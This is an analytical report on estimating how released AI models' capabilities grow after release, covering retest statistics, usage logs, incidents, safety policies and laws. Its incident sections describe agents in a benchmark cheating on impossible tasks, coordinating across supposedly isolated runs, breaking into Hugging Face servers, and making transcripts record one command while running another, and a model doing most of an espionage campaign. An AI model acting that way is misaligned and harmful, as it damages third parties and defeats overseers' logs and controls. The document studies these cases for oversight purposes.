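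A model's index score can change by more than half a point even when the model hasn't changed, because Epoch AI refits all the values together whenever new data arrive. Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99 points in an earlier Epoch AI data set and 153.06 in a later one. To look for real gains after release, a nowcaster would need to save each version of the data, as economists do with GDP estimates, and compare scores on individual benchmarks rather than the overall index.

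Item response theory could make such retests cheaper, because it shows which tasks are worth rerunning. Epoch AI applied it to individual questions when it built an index of mathematical ability. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is *σ*(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. For a question with success probability *p*, the information about the model's ability is

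$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

A question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives more than five times as much information about its ability as an equally discriminating question it has a 95% chance of answering correctly.

The same formula applies to METR's success curve. With a steepness *β* of 0.86, one attempt at each of 40 tasks near the model's horizon would estimate that horizon with a standard error of about a factor of 1.4. With 40 tasks that the model completes 95% of the time, the factor would be 2.3. These figures assume that the tasks are independent and that *β* is known. A small retest could therefore detect a threefold gain from a new scaffold but would often miss a gain of 30%. The tester would also have to watch for tasks that a new tool makes trivial, because their outdated difficulty ratings would exaggerate the model's improvement.

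## Usage logs, threat reports and incidents as evidence

People keep finding new uses for released models between benchmark runs. AI companies can see part of this use in their logs, and the public hears about some of the successes and accidents. This evidence can include things that no tester thought to try, such as a hacking group's private scaffold or a thousand agents working together. But nobody designed it as a measurement, so a nowcaster has to ask how each piece became known and what else could explain it.

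### How long people let Claude Code work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes usage logs from millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the API, the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

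The length rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new release, so better models probably did not cause all of this growth. Anthropic suggests that experienced users also came to trust the tool and tried more ambitious projects, and that the product improved. It concludes that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

Users hold agents back for several reasons. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. New users turned this off in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, most commonly to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked. The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as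 on the simplest. METR's tests involve no approvals, interruptions or clarifying questions, and mistakes in them have no real consequences.

Turn length is still a poor measure of ability. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and a confused one may run for an hour without making progress. From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled in about a month. Claude had not become less capable, and the new users probably brought different work. One also cannot compare a 45-minute turn with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, because that horizon counts human working time.

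Claude, rather than Anthropic's staff, read the conversations and labelled each one, for example by how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. It then grouped similar cases. The system discarded any group with too few cases or customers, and the researchers worked with the remaining descriptions and totals. They checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a case as having no person involved, but that it sometimes reported a person where there was none. The true share of the agents' API actions with a human in the loop is therefore probably lower than the reported 73%.

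Discarding small groups protects customers' privacy but also hides the cases that matter most for estimating dangerous ability. If three customers have built an unusually good hacking scaffold, their work will not appear in the results. Anthropic also has the least visibility into its API, where outsiders run their own scaffolds. It can't reliably link separate requests into one session, so it studied single actions. It often can't tell a real attack from a security test, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests.

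OpenAI has studied the logs of its coding agent, Codex, in a similar way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This mainly measures users' ambition, because it counts requests whether or not Codex completed them. The paper also found that 26.6% of users had adopted "skills", which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. That figure is more useful for a nowcast because it indicates how quickly an enhancement spreads from its inventor to other users, which release tests can't measure.

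To isolate gains since release, a company would need to follow the same users with the same model from month to month. A later study by Anthropic used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, or fewer than two each on average. A sample like that covers many users but would show little about how much any one of them had learned.

### Task success inside OpenAI

OpenAI has tried to measure how often agents succeed at the work its own researchers give them. On 18 November 2026 it published new estimates, grouped by how long a task would take a person. Agents finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

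One can turn these percentages into a rough time horizon, which OpenAI does not do. Put each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw METR's success curve through the two points. For October this gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}}{\ln 2} \approx 0.66, \qquad h = 2.8 \times e^{-0.16/0.66} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. The horizon would then have grown 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubled every five months. That is slower than the doubling every 3.6 months on METR's newest suite. Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best models can finish tasks of about a working week on that suite. An estimate from two points per month is crude, but the gap between two hours and a week is too large for that to explain. Everyday research tasks are often less clearly defined than test tasks,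 and under OpenAI's measure the agent gets no credit when a researcher steps in, even if it could have managed without help.

Human help makes a large difference to how many tasks agents finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents with some supervision finished more than 70% of such tasks, twice the unaided figure. The higher figure is the better guide to what an actor willing to supervise the agent could do.

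The doubling from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret because OpenAI's researchers got stronger models between March and October but may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that either could explain the rise. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

A change in the mix of tasks could raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, increasing the share of monitoring from one task in ten to four in ten would lift the overall rate from 30% to 47%. OpenAI's September report records a marked increase in the use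 of agents for monitoring between January and August. It also shows that researchers were delegating longer and more demanding tasks, which would have lowered the success rate, although grouping the tasks by length removes some of this effect.

The median researcher's daily use of agents also rose, from a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that usage has recently doubled about once a month. Some of the increase in spending came from more tasks, some from more expensive models, and some perhaps from longer attempts at the same task, which AISI's experiments suggest would raise the success rate.

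OpenAI could separate these causes by giving its March model a sample of October's tasks, with October's scaffold and budget. The difference between that result and the model's score in March would come from better use of the model, and the rest of the rise from newer models. Until someone does this, the series is good evidence that agents now do more of OpenAI's research work, but it doesn't show how much any one model has gained since release.

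The success rates in the September report are uncertain partly because an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If agents fail more often on those tasks, the published rates are too high. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports do not form a single series.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

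Companies' studies of ordinary use rarely reveal what a determined attacker can do. Threat reports, in which a company describes misuse its security staff have found, reveal more. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies. Goemans and colleagues cite the group's complex scaffold as an example of what bad actors can build around a released model. They argue that such scaffolds may add more capability as the underlying models improve.

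Anthropic reported that the group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes hindered the attackers by reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as secret.

The campaign set a lower bound on what a well-funded and skilled group could do with a model on sale in 2025. It is weaker evidence of how long the model could work alone. AISI's capped tests gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September, an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes on hacking tasks. This is compatible with the campaign's 80 to 90% figure, which measures the model's share of the work and not how difficult that work was. When people make the difficult decisions and check the results, a model that is reliable only on short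 tasks can still do most of the labour in a long operation.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and published its account about two months later. The group must have built and tested its scaffold before the detection, but outsiders don't know when, so the delay between the first success and public knowledge of it was at least two months. A nowcast made in October from public information would have missed the case.

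Nearly all public information about the campaign also comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. Anthropic could see the requests that reached Claude, but not everything the attackers did with other tools. It had commercial reasons both to play the episode down and to present its model as powerful and its security team as alert. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have had logs to examine.

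### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during a test that OpenAI was running. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack for METR from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to each other.

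OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a known flaw in a program to capture a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for others. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mostly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

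The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments, and some agents with little budget left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but could inform the rest. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a weakness in the company's systems, and hundreds of others switched to working on it. By that afternoon, a different agent could run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

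A simple calculation illustrates why communication can matter so much. Suppose an attack needs two discoveries, one after the other, and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each. If 1,200 agents work separately, a single agent has to make both, and the chance that any of them does is about 0.1%. If they share what they find, the chance that at least one of them makes a given discovery is

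$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%$$

All the agents can then start on the second discovery, so the chance of making both is about 49%. The example assumes that the agents search independently, which is not quite true of copies of one model. But it shows how a group can achieve something that repeated attempts by isolated agents almost never would.

Wijk and colleagues judged, without a direct comparison, that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, measured how one agent performs alone, and ExploitGym scores each agent separately, so neither measures what a group can do. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further experiments to know how hard the milestones were. They also note that the agents never found a general way to fool the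 scorer during the study period, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

The incident also doesn't show what any released model can do on its own, because the main model in the attack was an unreleased one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the attack used far more agents than most users would run. For a nowcast of GPT-5.6 Sol, the incident is a reason to extend the upper end of the range for actors who can afford hundreds of agents, but not to raise the estimate for someone who runs one.

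The agents also developed a way to make the transcript record one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they noticed were small tests, but the AI classifiers they used for the search missed some known examples, and a more careful deception would have been harder to find. A company that estimates capability from its agents' logs needs to keep those logs where the agents can't alter them.

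### What a success or a silence is worth

A confirmed success is evidence for a lower bound on what that combination of model and scaffold can do, whatever the release tests found. But one success doesn't establish a 50% time horizon, because the horizon depends on how often the agent succeeds, and incident reports seldom count the failures. An attacker who succeeds once in 500 attempts may still do a great deal of damage, even though that success rate would put the task far beyond the model's 50% horizon.

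Silence is much weaker evidence. Before the public can learn of a dangerous ability, someone has to attempt the act, get past the model's safeguards and be noticed, and then whoever notices has to publish. Suppose the ability exists and the chances of these four steps are 50%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The chance of a public report is then

$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.06$$

If a nowcaster thought beforehand that the model was as likely as not to have the ability, the absence of a report should change that probability very little:

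$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.94}{0.5 \times 0.94 + 0.5} \approx 48\%$$

If the chance of a report were 80% instead, the absence of one would lower the probability to 17%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a nowcaster has to estimate the chance of a report before treating a year without reports as reassuring. The absence of reports is informative for a closely monitored closed model, but almost uninformative for an open-weight model, which people can run unseen.

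AI incidents are too few and too varied for the corrections that epidemiologists apply to late reports, and publication is largely voluntary. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues to investigate and gave them more data when they asked, but it set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. They write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They also had to expand and revise their findings substantially as more data arrived. Nowcasters should therefore treat the first account of an incident as provisional, as economists do with the first estimate of GDP.

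Anecdotes can exaggerate what a model can do. People repeat the one spectacular success and forget the failures, and they may leave out how much a skilled person helped. The model may also have reported a success that never happened, as Claude did during the espionage campaign. The best way to check an anecdote is to try to reproduce the feat under controlled conditions, with the same model and scaffold, a known budget and no human help, and to count every attempt. This gives a success rate to compare with the release test.

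A reproduction of an incident has to include the conditions that made the original succeed. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, but this hardly contradicts the Hugging Face attack, which involved another model, a different target, exposed credentials and hundreds of agents. A fairer test would compare one long-running agent, many isolated agents, and many agents that share a message board, with the same total number of tokens for each setup. If only the agents sharing a message board succeeded, the gain would come from cooperation and not just from using more tokens.

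Such a test would be expensive at full size. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days on their investigation alone, without rerunning the attack. A trial with 50 agents would cost far less and could still show whether sharing helps, though it might miss effects that appear only in larger groups. If testers fail to reproduce a feat, they may have lacked the attackers' scaffold or patience, so the original feat, if well documented, should still count as a lower bound on what the model can do.

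## What company policies and laws require after release

A developer has reason to retest a released model after a well-documented incident, or after someone publishes a better scaffold on GitHub, but it isn't always required to. Requirements come from the companies' own safety policies and from newer laws. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Both the policies and the laws focus on new models, and they are much vaguer about an old model that becomes more capable as users find better ways to use it.

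### Anthropic's intervals and buffer

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require, and it committed Anthropic to pausing development if the safeguards could not be put in place in time. It also required Anthropic to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a developer that triples both its computing power and its algorithms' efficiency has increased its effective compute ninefold.

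Because ability could grow between tests, the tests had to raise the alarm while a model was still well short of a threshold. The policy set this safety buffer at a factor of six in effective compute. If effective compute grew fourfold before the next test, the buffer left for every other kind of gain was

$$\frac{6}{4} = 1.5$$

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed that year improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. One good scaffold discovered between two tests could have used up the buffer. The risk was smaller if the testers already used a similar scaffold, or if its gains on ordinary benchmarks did not carry over to dangerous tasks.

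In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it acknowledged that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence.

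Anthropic then extended the three-month interval to six months, because the short deadline had led staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with a request for "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect the results. By early 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but did not define that distance with a figure. Anthropic had good reasons to drop a number it could not measure, but the change removed the only margin that outsiders could have checked.

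Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July replaces the compute trigger with a schedule: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report covers every publicly available model as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The public could therefore be relying on information seven months old just before the next report is due.

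This schedule automatically covers older models, but it requires Anthropic only to analyze them, not to test them again. Anthropic may group similar models together, and nothing prevents it from reusing a score from release week. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more than 60 pages long, but only about one page covers models other than Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". That may be sensible if the older models are much weaker, but it leaves little room to discuss what users have learned to do with them.

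Two events require Anthropic to do an analysis outside the schedule. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The other is a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, which starts a 30-day deadline. A new scaffold, a fall in token prices or an incident involving an older public model does not trigger an analysis. The 2024 policy had a trigger for six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, but the current policy does not.

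### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), ties evaluations mainly to changes that OpenAI itself makes. It covers new frontier models, agents that substantially raise capability, and significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights. OpenAI has to reassess the model if such a change means its earlier report no longer reasonably applies.

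OpenAI's framework acknowledges that users can extend what a model can do. It treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and commits OpenAI to watching for better techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. This fits the evidence on scaffolds and token budgets better than a fixed claim about what a model can't do. But the framework sets no deadline for reassessment and gives no figure for the margin, so an outsider can't tell when OpenAI has failed to reassess.

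In May 2026, OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. The new framework applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

Google DeepMind started with evaluation intervals much like Anthropic's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In a February 2025 revision, it dropped both figures and promised to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". It kept a margin by setting an alert threshold on each early-warning test, meant to trigger if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind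 can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

Setting an alert threshold of this kind requires a forecast of how much capability the model will gain before the next test. For a released model, the forecast has to account for other people's scaffolds and budgets. The framework gives no method for making this forecast, which is not surprising given the difficulties Anthropic reported with its own buffer.

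### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The Code requires more after release than any of the three companies' own policies.

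Under the Code, a developer writes a model report before release explaining why the risks are acceptable. After release, the developer must carry out post-market monitoring to gather evidence on whether that justification still holds. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, public leaderboards, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and watching code repositories and forums. Goemans and colleagues cite this duty as a sign that post-release norms are beginning to emerge.

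The developer must also run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the model's life. It chooses the trigger points and must justify them in its framework. They can be based on time, training compute, inference compute, who has access to the model, or which tools it can use. The developer must update the model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its original justification for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples of such grounds include more inference compute, new tools, a serious incident and better evaluation methods.

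For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not changed, but nobody knows whether they have without a new measurement. A developer that looks only at the weights could conclude that nothing has changed, but that would be a poor reading of the Code, whose examples include tools and inference compute.

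The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for, among other things, "capability improvements after the time of assessment", but it gives no number.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review the framework once a year and publish a transparency report with each new model or "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The framework must explain when a modification counts as substantial. New York's RAISE Act, amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

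| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires a new report on a released model | Evidence against the original justification, or six months for the most capable models | A substantial modification | A substantial modification |
| Margin for later gains | Required, without a figure | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
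| Enforcer | The European Commission's AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The differences matter most when the developer has not changed the model. Suppose someone outside the company publishes a scaffold that triples an 18-month-old model's time horizon on hacking tasks. In Europe, the developer's monitoring should find the scaffold, and the developer would have to update its report if the gain undermined its safety argument. In California, the law by itself requires no new assessment, because the developer has not modified the model and a higher score is not an incident. California could still penalise a company that had promised a retest in its own framework and did not carry it out, but Stelling and colleagues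 point out that it is legally unclear what would count as such a violation.

The AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can also demand information, run its own evaluations and restrict a model's sale. It therefore does not have to accept a developer's view that a model's capabilities have not changed, but to test that view it needs staff who can build a good scaffold themselves.

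### How precise the companies' promises are

California's law enforces what a company has promised, so the wording of the promises matters. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published an audit of twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a risk-assessment organisation. They scored each framework against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

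A company that copied the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%. It would have scored only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas, which includes setting thresholds and tolerances. So a company that wanted a better way to set its safety margin could not simply have copied a competitor.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks also qualified important decisions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A promise to reassess "as needed" is weak in the same way, because the company that would pay for the test also decides whether it is needed. Stelling and colleagues add that better scaffolding can require new safeguards even if the model has not changed.

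The audit measured only companies' written policies, and a company may test more or less than its policy suggests. The audit came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the 34% refers to an older version, which still had the six-month trigger for enhancements.

### When an inability argument expires

Companies have often justified a release by arguing that the model is too weak to do serious harm. A formal version of this argument, with evidence for each step, is called an inability safety case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets one out for cyberattacks. The developer identifies the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and shows that the model fails at them even with good elicitation. The developer then argues that a model that can't do the test tasks can't give an attacker serious help with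 the real ones.

The argument that a model is safe because it can't help an attacker is attractive because it doesn't rely on safeguards, so it still holds if the model is jailbroken or stolen. But it requires an upper limit on what the model can do, and the model failing a test cannot establish that limit.

AISI's results show how such a safety case can be wrong on the day the developer signs it. Suppose a developer considers an 80% time horizon of eight hours on hacking tasks dangerous, and measures two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. The margin is fourfold, but the sevenfold gain that AISI found at 50 million tokens would exceed it. Any attacker who could afford about $10 an attempt could then get past the level the developer considers dangerous.

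A larger test budget would fix that error, but a scaffold invented a year later could still invalidate the argument. An inability case should therefore state the budget and scaffold it assumes, the margin it leaves, and the findings that would invalidate it. It also needs an expiry date, after which the developer has to produce new evidence or rely on safeguards instead.

Developers are finding these arguments harder to make for their newest models. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Instead of relying on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical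 cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because it puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model lacks the capability.

In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it said this was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. A company can therefore report that it has met a threshold of this kind before it has a test result, but outsiders can't easily check the expectation.

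Judgements about a model can also change long after the developer makes them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this disagreement almost four months after 15 July.

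### Evaluators inside the companies

METR could carry out that review because Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Its stated aim was to close the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what the company knows.

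Such access could supply most of the information that people lack when they estimate a model's current abilities. Evaluators could see the best scaffolds that staff use, scores at different token budgets, and usage logs that include the rare cases a privacy filter would keep out of published studies. They could also ask the company to rerun an old model with the current scaffold.

Publishing the findings is harder. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence they affected. Readers get METR's conclusions without most of the numbers, so they can't use those numbers in their own estimates.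 One compromise would be to publish a ratio, such as how much an old model's score had risen since release, without revealing the method behind the rise.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 16 November) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Both projects concern what models tend to do, and neither is designed to measure how much more capability users can now get out of a released model.

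OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the final version of a model, shortly before release, miss problems that arise earlier. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Outsiders who leave on release day also miss later gains, so evaluators who stay for only six weeks or four months are poorly placed to track them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive,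 Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing. A law could set how long these evaluators have access and guarantee a minimum that they may publish.

### Calendars, triggers and the cost of retesting

Testing a model on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing that its capabilities have changed. Scheduled tests can catch small improvements that add up slowly, and outsiders can see immediately if a company misses a date. But if an important technique appears at a random point in a six-month cycle, the next test is three months away on average.

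A trigger can be much faster, provided that someone sees the event and admits that it counts. Suppose a developer's monitoring team spots 60% of important new techniques and retests within two weeks, but misses the other 40%. With triggers alone, those 40% might never lead to a test. With a six-month calendar as well, the average delay is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 3 = 1.5 \text{ months}$$

which is half the delay with the calendar alone. The percentages are invented, but the two methods clearly cover each other's failures. Triggers also work best if the developer publishes them in advance, whether they are a new public record on a benchmark, a halving of token prices, a confirmed incident or an estimated probability of having crossed a threshold.

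The right interval depends on how fast abilities grow. Anthropic's policy uses a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute as an example of normal progress. At that pace, successive models would cross the old sixfold buffer in

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 6}{\ln 9} \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

If the pace of progress doubled, as the policy defines it, the same progress would take five months, and tests every six months would come too late. A company that expects this should test more often or widen its margin. Anthropic's maximum interval is still six months, though it must separately analyse a significantly more capable model.

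Frequent full tests would take a lot of resources, mainly staff time. METR needs one to two weeks for each time-horizon measurement. At that rate, retesting ten models every quarter would take 40 to 80 weeks a year, and one team might not be able to finish. Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that staff would meet the deadlines by doing weaker elicitation. A hurried retest can be worse than none if people take its low score as proof that nothing has changed.

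A small retest costs far less. Five attempts at each of 40 well-chosen hacking tasks, at AISI's average of $10 a run, would cost $2,000. Based on the earlier calculation with METR's success curve, even one attempt at each of 40 tasks near the model's horizon should usually be enough to detect a threefold gain. The EU's lighter evaluations could work this way, with a cheap test every quarter and a full one when the score changes or a trigger is met. Developers would have to replace some tasks regularly, because solutions leak.

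Retests also shouldn't depend on new releases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic stopped general releases of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Under a policy that required tests only at release, public testing would have stopped too, while millions of people kept using the older models and building better software around them.

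## What the cases share, and a worked capability nowcast

Any rule for retesting a released model, whether on a schedule or after a trigger, depends on an assumption about how much the model's abilities may have grown since the last test. A nowcast turns that assumption into a numerical estimate, made by weighing the available signals much as central banks and health agencies weigh theirs.

### Comparing the signals

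In the table, "bias" means the usual error relative to what a skilled and well-funded user can do with the model today.

| Signal | What it measures | Delay | Usual bias | Cost | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal evaluation | Success on fixed tasks with one scaffold and budget | At least one to two weeks; some models never get one | Low, and lower as the test ages | High, mostly staff time | Testers, then the public |
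| Developers' benchmark scores | Ability at release | None | High if developers publish only their best results | Very low | Everyone |
| Leaderboards and new scaffolds | The best result anyone has published | Weeks to months | Low if the best methods are secret, high if the scaffold fits the test too closely | Low | Everyone |
| Runs with more tokens | How ability grows with spending | Weeks | Low if scores are still rising at the limit | About $10 an attempt on hacking tasks | Testers |
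| Fine-tuning trials and contests | What outsiders can add | Weeks to months | Low | From under $40 to $1 million or more | Developers and organisers |
| Usage logs | What people ask for, and sometimes whether it works | None for the developer, months for the public | Low because users hold agents back, high if people help | Low once the system exists | Developers of closed models |
| Incidents and threat reports | Single feats | Often months | Low on what is possible, high on how reliably | Low to read, high to reproduce | Companies and victims |

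Almost every signal in the table can raise an estimate, but few can lower it, because that takes a serious attempt that fails, and people seldom publish their failures. Only formal evaluations and well-run trials record both successes and failures.

Even formal evaluations tend to underestimate what a model can do. Starace notes that METR treated the figures in its original time-horizon paper as reasonable lower bounds. If the testers used a weak scaffold or a small budget, their result needs an upward correction before any adjustment for the time since the evaluation.

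Old test runs may contain information that is not in the scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines transcripts of tasks that models solved correctly, on benchmarks that have become too easy to separate them. An AI judge that compared transcripts in pairs predicted the capability of 16 newer models better than a baseline without the transcripts. Simple features such as answer length did not help significantly. Comparing transcripts could add a signal for strong models with little extra work, but evaluators can't use transcripts from release week to measure what a later scaffold adds.

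### A nowcast with invented numbers

The following example uses invented inputs to show how the parts fit together. The latent variable *x* is the base-2 logarithm of a released model's 50% time horizon in hours, for one kind of user and one field of work. Adding 1 to *x* doubles the horizon. The model for month *t* is

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + 0.1 + u_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + e_t$$

The drift, 0.1, is the average monthly gain from better scaffolds, larger budgets and other enhancements. The shock *u* has a variance of 0.03, so the estimate becomes less certain every month. The signal *y* measures *x* with an error *e*, which has a variance of 0.60.

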